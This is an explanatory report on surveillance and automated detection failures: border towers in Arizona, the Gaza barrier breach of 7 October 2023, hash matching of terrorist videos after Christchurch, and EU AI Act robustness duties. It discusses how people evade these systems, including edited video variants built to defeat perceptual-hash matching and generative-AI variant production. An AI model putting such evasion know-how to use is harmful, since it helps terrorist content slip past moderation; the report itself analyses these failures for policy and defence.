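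Arrests are an ambiguous measure of a tower's effect because they depend on both how many people cross and the share agents catch. Suppose 100 people cross a zone each week and agents catch 50. After a tower goes up, 40 cross and agents catch 36. Arrests have fallen by 28%, but the share caught has risen from 50% to 90%. Arrests would also fall to 36 if 100 people still crossed and agents caught only 36% of them.

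Defense One (2026) summarises RAND's study as showing that some towers hindered agents, but the study's own conclusion is more cautious. A response in HSToday argued that arrests often fall because people move to another area, and that analysts can't attribute the fall to one technology or use it to judge that technology. It added that comparisons between types of tower must allow for terrain, because CBP generally puts the remote video systems near fences and lights, where radar would not work well. This difference in placement is a good reason not to rank the tower types by their effect on arrests.

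One official quoted in the RAND study said that migrants had begun to "walk around the viewshed", the area a tower can see. This adaptation appears simple, and it would work the same way whether a person or a program was watching the screen.

### Routes and deaths in the Arizona desert

If people go around the towers, some may die on the detour. Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, tested this in one busy corridor in southern Arizona. They modelled the energy needed to walk across the terrain, then compared the results with changes in surveillance equipment and with the places where searchers had found human remains. They found a significant correlation between the locations of the equipment, the routes people took and the locations of the remains. They attribute this to surveillance pushing people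 onto harder ground.

The older term "funnel effect" refers to how heavier policing of border cities in the 1990s pushed crossings into the desert. Jones observes in *Prevention-by-Deterrence Policies Have Counterintuitive Relationship to Migrant Death Crisis* that deaths in the Border Patrol's Tucson sector remained high even as fewer people entered. Chambers and colleagues argue that the towers have caused a further shift in crossings within the desert.

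The correlation may not reflect cause and effect. CBP tends to put towers where people already cross, so some of the link may come from routes influencing tower placement. Fences, patrols and smuggling networks also changed in the same years. The location of a body shows where someone died, and whether it is found depends on where people search, sometimes long after the death.

There is also no reliable count of crossings, so no one knows what percentage of journeys end in death. More bodies in an area could mean that the route became more dangerous or that more people used it. Border Patrol figures cited by The Conversation average 359 deaths a year from fiscal 1998 to 2021, which is probably a severe undercount.

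RAND's result strengthens the case for displacement because it uses different data and a different method, although it also concerns Arizona, where all the integrated fixed towers stood. Defense One cites a 2025 study in *Political Geography* that found that people who avoided the surveilled zones lost twice as much water. These findings make it likely that towers move some crossings onto more dangerous ground. They can't be used to estimate how many people have died as a result, and none of the studies tested the newer autonomous towers.

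### Deaths within range of a tower

José Morales Bernal, 31, crossed into the United States in April 2024. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) reports that he was within range of three towers, which should have set off alerts and responses. Landfill workers saw him before any agent did. He was later found dead of exposure, 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest tower.

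*MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026) summarises an investigation that compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were found with the positions of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, most of them outside the towers' blind spots.

These deaths are among the few misses that leave physical evidence. They can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the count leaves out people who got through alive and people whom a tower detected in time. They also don't refute displacement. Nearly three-quarters of the deaths occurred out of range, but without a count of how many people walked through each area, that share doesn't show whether being near a tower made death more or less likely.

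Anduril, which makes the autonomous towers, pointed out in reply that a death within range does not prove that the software failed. The tower may have been broken, or a hill may have blocked its view. Current and former agents and officials also said that algorithms had classified groups of people as cattle, and that there were too few agents to answer every alert.

Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by checking the footage and alert logs for each death. But CBP has no process for this, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), and it usually deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Some bodies lay undiscovered for weeks or months, so the relevant footage may have been deleted before they were found.

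### The Border Patrol's case and its critics

The Border Patrol argues that a tower lets a few agents watch an area that would otherwise need many. Senior agents told the inspector general that remote video had doubled their operational capability and helped them see how people travelled and whether anyone was armed. These are the judgements of experienced users, but the agency has no reliable measurements to test them against.

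Supporters also say that finding people sooner saves lives. The Border Patrol responded to 3,302 rescue events in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, but that total does not show how many began with a tower. CBP could test the claim far more directly by recording how each rescue began than by counting arrests.

Critics make two arguments that can seem contradictory. EFF says the towers are political theatre and do not work, while Chambers told Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that there is "no humanitarian way to surveil the border" because people take deadlier routes to avoid it. Both could be partly right, since a tower can scare people into avoiding its field of view without helping to catch them. Defense One raises the possibility that AI towers could cover enough ground to leave people no practical way around them, though nobody has shown that they do.

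Privacy groups would object to the towers even if they worked perfectly. EFF notes that some cameras near the fence in Arizona can see into homes on both sides. EPIC, another privacy organisation, warns in *Traveler Screening and Border Surveillance* that technology first used at the border tends to spread inland, and gives facial recognition at airports as an example.

CBP is considering drones that would launch from docking stations when a tower or sensor raises an alert. Procurement records published in November 2026 specify take-off within five minutes, and ideally three, but Rahman reports that the agency has not decided to buy any. Drones that launch this quickly could help with the alerts that agents are too busy to answer, but they would not launch for a person the software had mistaken for an animal.

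## The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

In southern Israel, an armed group deliberately disabled cameras, whereas those on the American border failed through faults and slow repairs. On 7 October 2023, about 5,000 gunmen from Hamas, the militant group that ruled Gaza, and other Palestinian groups broke through the barrier around the territory. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*. Israel's military campaign in response had killed at least 48,365 people in Gaza by late February 2025, according to the territory's Hamas-run health ministry.

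There is no public evidence that the attackers fooled an AI model, and little that the barrier depended on one, though it carried a great deal of technology and many people soon called the breach a high-tech failure. The attackers destroyed sensors instead of hiding from them, and Israeli commanders had been discounting warnings of a large attack for years.

### A barrier built mainly against tunnels

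During the 2014 war, Israel found that Hamas had dug tunnels under the border. Two years later it decided to build a new barrier, which it completed in December 2021. The barrier is about 40 miles (65 km) long, with a deep concrete wall and sensors below ground and a 20-foot (6-metre) fence above.

Most of the barrier's budget paid for its underground section. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, puts the total at about 5 billion shekels, of which 122 million, or 2.4%, paid for the fence. According to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*, the fence copied a design that had stopped migrants on the Egyptian border. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Tel Aviv's Institute for National Security Studies, told Globes that planners had in mind an incident in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, crossed a fence with a ladder.

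Dany Tirza, a former head of the military's fence administration, said in *Failure at the Fence*, a PBS and Washington Post documentary, that the fence was meant to stop a few people, not an army. One officer told N12 it was supposed to delay attackers for 15 minutes. The Defence Ministry also says it built the fence to counter infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives, and that the barrier disrupted more than 30 tunnels.

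The underground wall may therefore have worked as intended. The military's inquiry found that the wall pushed Hamas towards plans that avoided tunnels, much as towers in Arizona seem to have pushed migrants onto other routes. But officials had told residents that the fence would keep attackers out.

### What the sensors did and where AI is only assumed

Towers along the fence carried cameras, infrared sensors and radar, and the manufacturer says the towers can detect a person almost six miles away. Balloons carried long-range cameras to monitor trouble spots. Soldiers known as lookouts, most of them young women, monitored the feeds from operations rooms near the border. Some towers also carried machine guns, which soldiers could fire by remote control after a sensor raised an alert.

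A person decided whether to shoot. Rotem Horowitz, who monitored the feeds for two years, told PBS that operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before they could act. They usually fired near people who approached the fence, to scare them off.

The alerts were automatic, but the public record does not show whether they came from a trained model or a simpler motion sensor. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* calls the guns autonomous but documents none that chose a target or fired by itself, and Horowitz's account contradicts that description.

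Israeli officials launched the barrier with promises of autonomous systems and robots, but people who worked on it told N12 that those promises were largely unfulfilled. One officer said that two robots patrolled when journalists came and otherwise did nothing, and that the defence establishment knew the "smart barrier" was a fiction. These sources were anonymous and may have wanted to distance themselves from a disaster. The ministry replied that the sensors had given early warning and real-time information, but it did not mention autonomy.

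The automation of intelligence work is better documented. Roni Numa, a retired general investigating how the military handled Hamas's attack plan, said he was shocked that "very serious people" had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Such software can transcribe a call, but an analyst still has to know the culture to interpret it. Numa did not say how many listeners the military had replaced, or identify a conversation the software got wrong.

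Rimer, a former security official, adds in the opinion article *October 7 failure* that alert systems at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, were offline in the hours before the attack and another important system was shut down for a holiday. The article gives no source for this. If this is right, these systems failed because nobody was running them, so the attackers did not need to deceive them.

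### Destroyed sensors and a single control system

Hamas disabled cameras, remote weapons and communications by force. An army spokesperson denied rumours of a cyberattack, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*. Early accounts said the attackers had breached the fence in about 30 places. The military later counted 114 breaches, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The later count is probably higher because investigators had by then examined the whole line.

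The military had lost part of its view before the attack because some observation balloons were out of service, though reports differ on how many. PBS found that three of the seven balloons were out of service and needed maintenance, and that their cameras were an old model no longer in production. Israel National News, reporting on a military inquiry, says that three of five balloons were working, while Globes says that all three had stopped weeks earlier and that repairs had to wait until after the holidays. The counts may cover different stretches of the border. Horowitz said operators had complained about the balloons for as long as she had served.

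The lookouts did detect the attack. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, an account of the military's inquiry into the base at Nahal Oz, says they reported the breach in real time and kept reporting when they knew gunmen were heading for them. PBS shows video of a remote weapon firing on a group near the fence. A more accurate detector would have added little, because the failures came after detection. Too few soldiers were close enough to respond, and commanders could not piece together what was happening.

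Tirza told PBS that one control system ran the command network for the whole area and that the attackers cut it. Helicopters arrived but could not fire, because nobody on the ground could tell the crews where Israeli forces were. The Times of Israel, citing Israeli officials who spoke to The New York Times, says many commanders were also together in one base, which the gunmen overran. The military concluded that its Gaza Division was "effectively defeated for several hours".

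A single point of failure is a part whose loss disables everything else. Suppose 20 towers each independently have a 30% chance of being knocked out. The chance of losing all 20 is less than one in a billion. But if every tower reports through one control centre that has a 10% chance of being knocked out, the chance of losing all coverage is 10%, and it would still be 10% with 20 more towers.

A second centre with the same 10% risk would cut the chance of losing both to 1%, but only if the two fail independently. Two centres in the same base or on the same cable could be lost together. Eviatar Matania, the founder of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told Globes that such systems always need backups so that no single weakness can bring everything down. He said the air force flies several models of aircraft for this reason.

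### The warnings and why commanders discounted them

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its core investigations into the attack in February 2025. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* describes their findings on the years before the attack, and Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* covers the hours before it. Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, draws lessons from the case for US intelligence.

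| When | Warning | What happened to it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | Evidence that Hamas was planning a large attack | Officers judged the plan unrealistic or a long-term aspiration | BBC |
| July 2022 | A general ordered preparations based on the plan | No action followed | Zitun |
| Months before | Lookouts reported unusual movements near the fence | Reports reached division command, which did not read them as preparations for an attack | Israel National News |
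| Months before | Intelligence staff began to see the plan as concrete | The new assessment did not reach senior intelligence officials | BBC |
| Weeks or days before | A sergeant in Unit 8200 wrote that Hamas had practised the plan | A senior officer called the sergeant's warnings imaginary | Hanauer and Connell |
| The night before | Five signs, including dozens of Israeli SIM cards activated in Gaza | Officials found a harmless explanation for each | Ynetnews |

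Israeli officers called the plan "Jericho Wall". N12 says military intelligence received it in 2018, while JNS dates this to 2022. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of it two weeks into the war.

These warnings were discounted mainly because of a settled belief that Hamas did not want a large war. After 11 days of fighting in 2021, Israeli leaders thought they had deterred it. Anyone who believed this could explain each new sign as training or bravado, and the military report found that nobody had discussed in depth the question "What if we are wrong?" Hamas encouraged the mistake. Yaron Finkelman, the general who ordered preparations in 2022, had warned of this kind of deception, but Zitun cites the journalist Ronen Bergman's report that Finkelman fell for it in a telephone assessment at 3 a.m. on 7 October.

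On the night before the attack, officials also reasoned that similar signs had appeared before and nothing had followed. That argument has some merit. If the same signs had appeared on 20 earlier nights without an attack, an officer might reasonably estimate about a 5% chance of one the next night.

But a 5% chance can still justify precautions if their burden is less than a twentieth of the harm they would prevent. Giora Eiland, a retired general, made this point to Globes using a figure of 10%. Commanders could have woken the troops at 4 a.m., put them in position and sent up an unmanned aircraft for a few hours, without calling up reserves or asking the cabinet. Doing this even 20 nights a year would have been a small burden compared with what happened.

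Intelligence officials also held back because visible troop preparations might lead Hamas to realise that Israel had detected its secret activity and work out how. The inquiry concluded that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing any source. It also found that each decision-maker had only part of the information, and that a single authority with all of it would probably have issued an alert.

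One of the military's investigations found that nobody had seen any sign of the attack in advance, even at the lowest level of intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the sergeant's email and the lookouts' reports, unless it means only that nobody knew the date. A committee of experts led by the retired general Sami Turgeman began reviewing the investigations in March 2025 and presented its findings that November. According to Israel National News, it concluded that units had gathered high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if analysts had examined it professionally.

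Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and chosen not to track lower-ranking commanders, which left gaps in Israel's intelligence. Even so, Israel had enough information to justify precautions.

### The case that remote surveillance weakened the defence

Critics of the technology argue that the barrier made the army feel safe enough to remove the people it needed when the barrier failed. The IDF's investigation supports them, finding that the barrier created a false sense of security and that confidence in it led to fewer troops on the border. The Center for Israel Education lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the investigation's findings.

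Avner Barnea, a former officer of the Shin Bet security service, told Globes that anyone who believes a fence will stop every threat will think half a battalion on standby is enough, and won't ask what to do if the technology collapses, although the enemy can see where the equipment stands. In 2019, Israeli colonel Yehuda Vach wrote in a military journal that the fence created an illusion of safety. A former adviser on tunnel warfare told N12 that he had proposed an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and look for a way through, but he did not think it had ever taken place.

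Before the war, Southern Command's worst case was an infiltration by about 70 attackers at two points. On 7 October about 5,000 came, and the Gaza Division had 671 soldiers stationed with it that day.

The garrison was small for several reasons, which weakens this case. The army had moved forces to the West Bank. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) reports that the border force was the minimum for everyday threats because Iran and Hezbollah took priority. At Nahal Oz, where a single sentry guarded the base, about half the soldiers were at home under a General Staff policy that assumed attackers would strike only on weekdays. Globes itself notes that the army began cutting its guard on border communities right after the 2014 war, years before the new barrier existed. No published figure shows how much of the reduction was due to the technology.

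More soldiers might not have been enough, either. Twice the garrison would still have been outnumbered nearly four to one over the day. But the attackers came in waves, and a force that was awake and in position would have done far better than that ratio suggests.

### The case that commanders' assumptions mattered more

In *The October 7 Hamas attack*, written within weeks of the attack, Carchidi (2023) argues that the technology mostly did what its designers intended. Carchidi found no sign that AI systems had failed suddenly on data unlike their training data, as engineers worry they might. Hamas had worked around the equipment's limits, and planners had provided too little backup and misjudged what the equipment was for.

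Hanauer and Connell blame civilian leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza, and defence and intelligence leaders for failing to question their assumptions or listen to junior staff. They say a rigid hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from women, including the lookouts. They argue that Israel could probably have prevented or greatly contained the conflict with the information it already had.

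The Turgeman committee listed six main causes, including a false picture of Hamas, weak intelligence analysis, the failure to deal with "Jericho Wall" and poor decisions on the night. None of them is a fault in the technology. The lookouts' reports are the strongest evidence for this, because the cameras and the people watching them produced a warning that officers received and misread. Better equipment would have given the same officers more of these reports.

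But commanders assumed that Hamas could not get through partly because they trusted the barrier. During the night before the attack, Halevi concentrated on a possible underground attack and asked for an immediate check of the barrier, according to Israel National News. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026), a former head of the Palestinian department in military intelligence, lists confidence in technology alongside groupthink and contempt for the enemy. Even Hanauer and Connell count heavy reliance on technology for short-term warning among the problems.

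Commanders' assumptions best explain why Israel was surprised, because no sensor could have made them act on reports they had already dismissed. Reliance on remote systems better explains why the surprise was so deadly. If the army had expected an attack, it could have used troops on the ground to cover for the single control system. A stronger garrison and a separate backup network would probably have saved lives even though commanders were wrong about Hamas. The evidence for the assumptions is stronger because it includes documents and messages from before the attack, while the link between the barrier and the small garrison rests mainly on later judgements.

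Both conclusions depend heavily on the military's investigations of itself. The Turgeman committee graded 25 of these investigations and found a few unsatisfactory, and Bob reports in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* that five had to be redone. The military's investigations did not examine the government's decisions.

### What had changed by late 2026

Halevi took responsibility and resigned. His successor, Eyal Zamir, released several senior officers from reserve duty and reprimanded others. After the Turgeman report, Zamir set up a team under the deputy chief of staff to add the report's lessons to the army's work plan. The committee had asked the army to plan for surprise wars, make early warning the intelligence directorate's top priority, revise the doctrine for defending border regions and train headquarters staff better. None of the committee's five published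 recommendations concerns the barrier's sensors or a backup for its control system. Israel National News reports that the IDF recommended mandatory protection standards for border outposts, including armoured buildings and trenches.

In 2025 the army left a post at the Urim base unguarded for about 12 hours with 60 lookouts inside. It called this "a serious error", according to Ynetnews' *IDF lookout post on Gaza border was left unguarded for 12 hours*.

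The lookouts' complaints have also returned. *IDF silencing female observers again on Gaza threat, watchdog warns* (Busheri, 2026) describes an August 2026 report by the October Council, an unofficial group that campaigns for an independent inquiry. Lookouts told the council that Hamas was testing the army's responses and that approvals to act came slowly. At the report's launch, a bereaved mother read out a letter in which a serving lookout's mother said commanders threatened her daughter for reporting failures. Because the council is a campaign group and most of its witnesses are anonymous, its report can't show how widespread the problem is, but it suggests that some lookouts still do not trust the people who receive their warnings.

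Numa was still investigating "Jericho Wall" in July 2026. Halevi has called for a state commission of inquiry, which could question politicians as well as officers, but Israel still had none on the third anniversary of the attack, according to *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026). Government critics warn that the longer Israel waits, the more evidence it will lose.

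## Terrorist videos and automated matching online

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a technology industry body, activated its emergency procedure in response to Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, according to its public log, *Incident Response Activity*. Attackers increasingly film their attacks, and platforms then have to find the videos. People who post these videos want an audience, so they try to get the files past the software that checks uploads.

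### Matching known files and classifying new ones

Platforms use two main tools to find terrorist videos. Matching checks whether an upload is a copy of something a reviewer has already judged. A classifier estimates whether new material resembles the terrorist material in its training data.

Matching relies on hashes, often called digital fingerprints, which are short strings of numbers that software computes from a file. The simplest kind changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms also use perceptual hashes, which summarise the coarse pattern of a picture, so similar pictures have similar hashes.

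If each fingerprint is a row of 256 ones and zeros, two unrelated pictures will usually differ in about 128 positions, give or take 16. If the software declares a match only when 30 positions or fewer differ, unrelated pictures will practically never match by chance, which is why matching is so precise. But the software will miss an altered copy that differs in 45 positions, even though it is far closer to the original than an unrelated picture would be. Raising the limit to 45 would catch that copy but also produce some false matches, because real pictures are not random and two dark, grainy clips may have a lot in common.

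Unlike matching, a classifier can flag a video that nobody has seen before. It makes more errors because it judges whether a video belongs to a type, and harmless videos can look much like violent ones. It also needs many thousands of examples, as Rosen (2019) explained for Facebook in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. Facebook had plenty of examples of nudity and of propaganda from organised groups, but very few videos like the one a gunman broadcast from Christchurch.

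### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. Facebook's classifier did not flag the video. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, said such attacks were too rare to supply enough training data. He added that a classifier might also flag thousands of livestreamed video games, which could cause reviewers to miss a real attack.

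No viewer reported the broadcast while it was live either. It had fewer than 200 views in that time, and the first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook prioritised reports about recently live videos only if they mentioned suicide, so this one went through the ordinary procedure. The New Zealand police alerted the company, which removed the video within minutes. By then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, and Facebook believes the wider circulation began there.

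Some people suggested a short delay on live broadcasts, like the one television stations use. Rosen replied that a delay would not help with millions of broadcasts a day and would slow down the reports that rescuers depend on. His second point is weaker in this case because no one reported the video during the broadcast.

### Checking the figure of 1.5 million

In *Update on New Zealand*, another Facebook statement, Sonderby (2019) said the company removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Rosen put the number removed after posting at about 300,000, which is consistent with Sonderby's figures. Facebook therefore blocked about 80% of the copies it found before anyone could see them. On average, it removed about 17 copies a second, three or four of which had already appeared on the site.

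The 80% is the share blocked at upload among the copies Facebook found, not among all the copies people tried to upload. If another 300,000 had stayed up unnoticed, the share would have been 67%. The number of missed copies is unknown, but it was not zero, since Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported copies still on Facebook a year later.

Facebook also did not publish how long the 300,000 copies stayed up or how many people watched them. Its figure of about 4,000 views covers only the original video. If each copy had been viewed ten times, the copies would have had three million views.

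Other missing details could raise or lower the 80%. Blocking starts only after a reviewer has fingerprinted the video, so the share blocked was probably lower in the first hours, when interest was growing fastest, but Facebook gave no hourly figures. Ten attempts by one person to post the same file may have counted as ten blocked copies, which would raise the total without protecting more viewers.

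Rosen said Facebook found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. That is roughly 1,900 copies per version, so most uploads were copies of a version the company already knew or would soon find. Facebook still had to find each version once, and copies could get through until it did.

Rosen said a core group kept uploading versions of the video edited to defeat the software, while a larger number of people changed it unintentionally when they shared it. The company did not say how many versions came from each group. Facebook began comparing soundtracks as well as pictures, which gave it a second, independent chance of a match.

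Facebook's earlier success with matching had come mostly from official propaganda by groups such as ISIS. According to Rosen, that material reaches a committed following, and neither news organisations nor ordinary users spread it widely. It therefore produced fewer versions, and the good results on it were little guide to how well matching would work on a widely discussed video. Facebook later raised its total of removed items to 4.5 million, but this covers all content related to the attack, not only copies of the video.

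### The shared database

A platform can share a video's fingerprint, or hash, without sharing the video. GIFCT, which four companies founded in 2017, runs a database of these hashes. A member that finds terrorist material adds its hash, and other members compare new uploads with the list. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so removal is not automatic. GIFCT says a person reviews the match first. But after the Christchurch attack, Facebook automatically removed videos that resembled the one it had fingerprinted.

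The database at first covered only images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIS. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT added attackers' own recordings, and later manifestos. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counted about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, about 123,500 more than a year earlier. The number of distinct items had grown by 38,000 in 2024 but stayed at about 408,000 in 2025, so most of the new hashes probably came from other versions of items already in the database.

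GIFCT had 39 member platforms by then. TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic were among the seven that joined in 2025, while X, which had been a founding member as Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work. Only members can use the database, and not all of them do. TikTok was not on the list of platforms that had connected or were connecting to it.

There were 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label, but not necessarily that many versions of the video, since one version can have many hashes. The label with the most hashes, 119,764, was for the filmed murder of one man in Udaipur, India, in 2022, so the counts don't show how deadly an attack was or how many people saw it.

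GIFCT's emergency procedure also dates from the Christchurch attack. The table shows how often GIFCT has activated it and how often it did so because attackers' own footage or similar material was circulating.

| Year | Activations | With attackers' own material |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to 21 October | at least 23 | at least 9 |

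The last row includes the activations in the log plus two from October, for attacks in Bistrița, Romania, and Kuching, Malaysia. In an earlier report, GIFCT (2025) counted seven activations for 2024, including two that the log omits. GIFCT broadened the procedure in September 2025, so the middle column overstates the rise. The right-hand column is more comparable over time and suggests that attackers' recordings have become a more frequent problem.

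Cutting off a livestream quickly does not prevent copies. When a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch stopped the broadcast within two minutes, according to *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022). The database it describes now holds 46,280 hashes from that attack.

In May 2026 two gunmen killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego and streamed the attack on a private video call, which no public platform's classifier could have examined. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* reported that at least three people watched and one urged another to have the police called. It is not clear whether anyone called them. The gunmen's manifesto appears to describe them as "sons" of the Christchurch attacker.

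GIFCT activated its procedure the next day and ended it just under 46 hours later. In that time, members added about 110 visually distinct items (GIFCT, 2026). Facebook alone found more than 800 versions in the days after the Christchurch attack. Better cooperation may explain part of the difference, but so may a smaller audience or less searching. GIFCT's count also excludes copies on non-member sites.

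### Generative AI as a source of variants and as a detector

Matching is weakest against altered copies. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms deal with terrorist material, has warned that generative AI could in future turn one image or video into thousands of variants that get past matching. The AI working group of GIFCT (2025) said in December 2025 that violent groups already use generative models to translate, refine and mass-produce material, often to evade moderation.

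There is still no evidence of a large effect. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found that many groups had experimented with AI but had been relatively slow to adopt it. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a description of such use as "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". The article suggests that followers may distrust machine-made propaganda, and that producing more material does not bring more attention when everyone else is also producing more.

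GIFCT's own counts also suggest that its members did not detect a flood of AI-made versions of famous attack videos. Such a flood should have multiplied the hashes for some of those attacks. But among the eleven attacks that already had labels at the end of 2024, Christchurch's share of the hashes was 30.7% then and 30.6% a year later, and the other large shares barely changed. The simplest explanation is that members added few hashes for any of the eleven. The database would not include variants that every member failed to detect, so these counts do not rule out a flood of successful ones.

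People can also make new material without AI. In October 2026 TikTok removed 37 videos and seven accounts after outside groups reported them, according to *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026), by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE). GPAHE said that some of the videos recreated mass shootings inside a video game. A re-creation shares no frames with the original, so matching cannot connect the two. A classifier has to tell it apart from ordinary gaming footage, the same difficulty Rosen described seven years earlier.

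AI may also help defenders, because a model that processes a video's caption, soundtrack and picture together should be better than a fingerprint at telling a recruitment video from a news report about one. There are few published measurements of how well this works on terrorist videos. GIFCT's working group lists three limits of moderation on AI products: gaps in language and region, mistaken removal of lawful speech, and a lack of resources at small companies. All three probably apply to video platforms too.

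Some organisations already combine software with human checks. Tech Against Terrorism uses both to verify its own list of 213,512 hashed items from an archive of 53,990 files. It says context often decides whether an item breaks the law or a platform's rules.

### Removed journalism and lost evidence

A platform can correctly match a video's fingerprint and still be wrong to remove it, because the same footage can appear in propaganda, a news bulletin or a lawyer's file.

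After Christchurch, Facebook chose to remove every copy of the attack video, including copies shared to raise awareness and segments in news reports. Rosen defended the policy by citing the video's severity, and said that television channels and websites that showed it had helped it spread. Some people had posted the video to condemn the attack, so the 1.5 million removals that Facebook counted as successes include an unknown number of these posts and of news clips. Because the policy covered this material, better software would only have removed it more thoroughly.

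Classifiers can also remove evidence by mistake. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and soon removed footage and whole channels that documented the war in Syria. It later restored some of them. Also in 2017, the International Criminal Court relied partly on social media videos of killings when it issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that about 11% of the social media posts it had cited as evidence of abuses were no longer available. Uploaders may have deleted some of these posts themselves, so the figure is not a rate of wrongful removal.

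Blocking at upload makes such losses harder to see. If a platform removes a video after a week, a researcher may have saved it or noticed that it has gone. If the platform blocks it at once, nobody outside the company except the uploader knows it existed. The person who filmed it could appeal, but people who film war crimes are sometimes in prison, dead or without an internet connection.

A shared database can spread one company's mistake to others. About 76% of the hashes labelled by behaviour are labelled "glorification of terrorist acts", a judgement that depends heavily on context. By the end of 2025, other members had commented on only about 2% of all hashes. They overwhelmingly agreed with the original decision, but the 2% were not a random sample, so this does not show that the decisions on the other 98% were right.

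It may be impossible to check entries in the shared database later, because GIFCT does not store the videos, companies delete their own copies after a set period, and it is extremely difficult to reconstruct a picture from its hash. Tech Against Terrorism keeps the files behind its list, so it can re-examine a disputed entry, but it must also guard a large collection of terrorist material. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* recommended ways to make the shared database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT said it would implement during 2025.

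### Movement to smaller sites

When large platforms remove a video, some of its audience looks elsewhere. Fisher and Bradley (2025), in *Gore and Violent Extremism*, studied websites devoted to graphic violence. They found that these sites host thousands of videos of terrorist violence, have no safety features for users or children, and have attracted more visitors in recent years. The growth came from interest in current wars, so stricter moderation on large platforms can't explain all of it. Most of the sites let visitors download videos or share them on social media, so a platform may have to block footage of the same attack again months after it removed the first copies. The San Diego recording circulated on sites of this kind.

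Many file-sharing services lack the staff to look for terrorist material, though some would remove it if they knew it was there. Researchers at the Counter Extremism Project, which tracks extremist material online, found 16 uploads of two pro-ISIS videos on six such services. Four of the six removed the videos after the researchers reported them. One of the four was a GIFCT member with access to the shared database, but matching can find a new video only after somebody has added its hash.

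## What law and testing standards require of these systems

GIFCT's members can choose what to do about a match and how hard to look for altered copies. But from December 2027, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) will require companies that sell police and border systems in the EU to make many of these systems resistant to people who try to alter their output.

### The duty in Article 15

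The Act's most detailed requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, set out in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including tampering with training data and the use of inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, which the Article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

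Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum miss rate. Makers must reach an "appropriate" level of robustness, and their technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy levels and, under Article 13, cover the robustness and cybersecurity for which the maker tested it. A buyer will therefore be entitled to ask what was tested, but the Act does not specify which result is good enough.

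It is also unclear how far the duty covers ordinary obfuscation. A computed pattern plainly exploits a weakness in a model. Pulling up a scarf also changes the system's output, but a court might hesitate to call a covered face a system vulnerability. The fourth paragraph may cover such cases, because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from their interaction with people. Either way, the duty binds the companies and authorities responsible for the system and doesn't make wearing a scarf unlawful.

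Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that Article 15 has shortcomings, and want standards-writers to connect its legal terms to those used in machine-learning research. Researchers distinguish failures caused by an adversary from failures under natural changes, such as the rain that interfered with the cameras in Paris. A product can handle one kind of problem well and the other badly, so a single "robustness" score would be of little use to a police force.

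### Which police and border systems the duty covers

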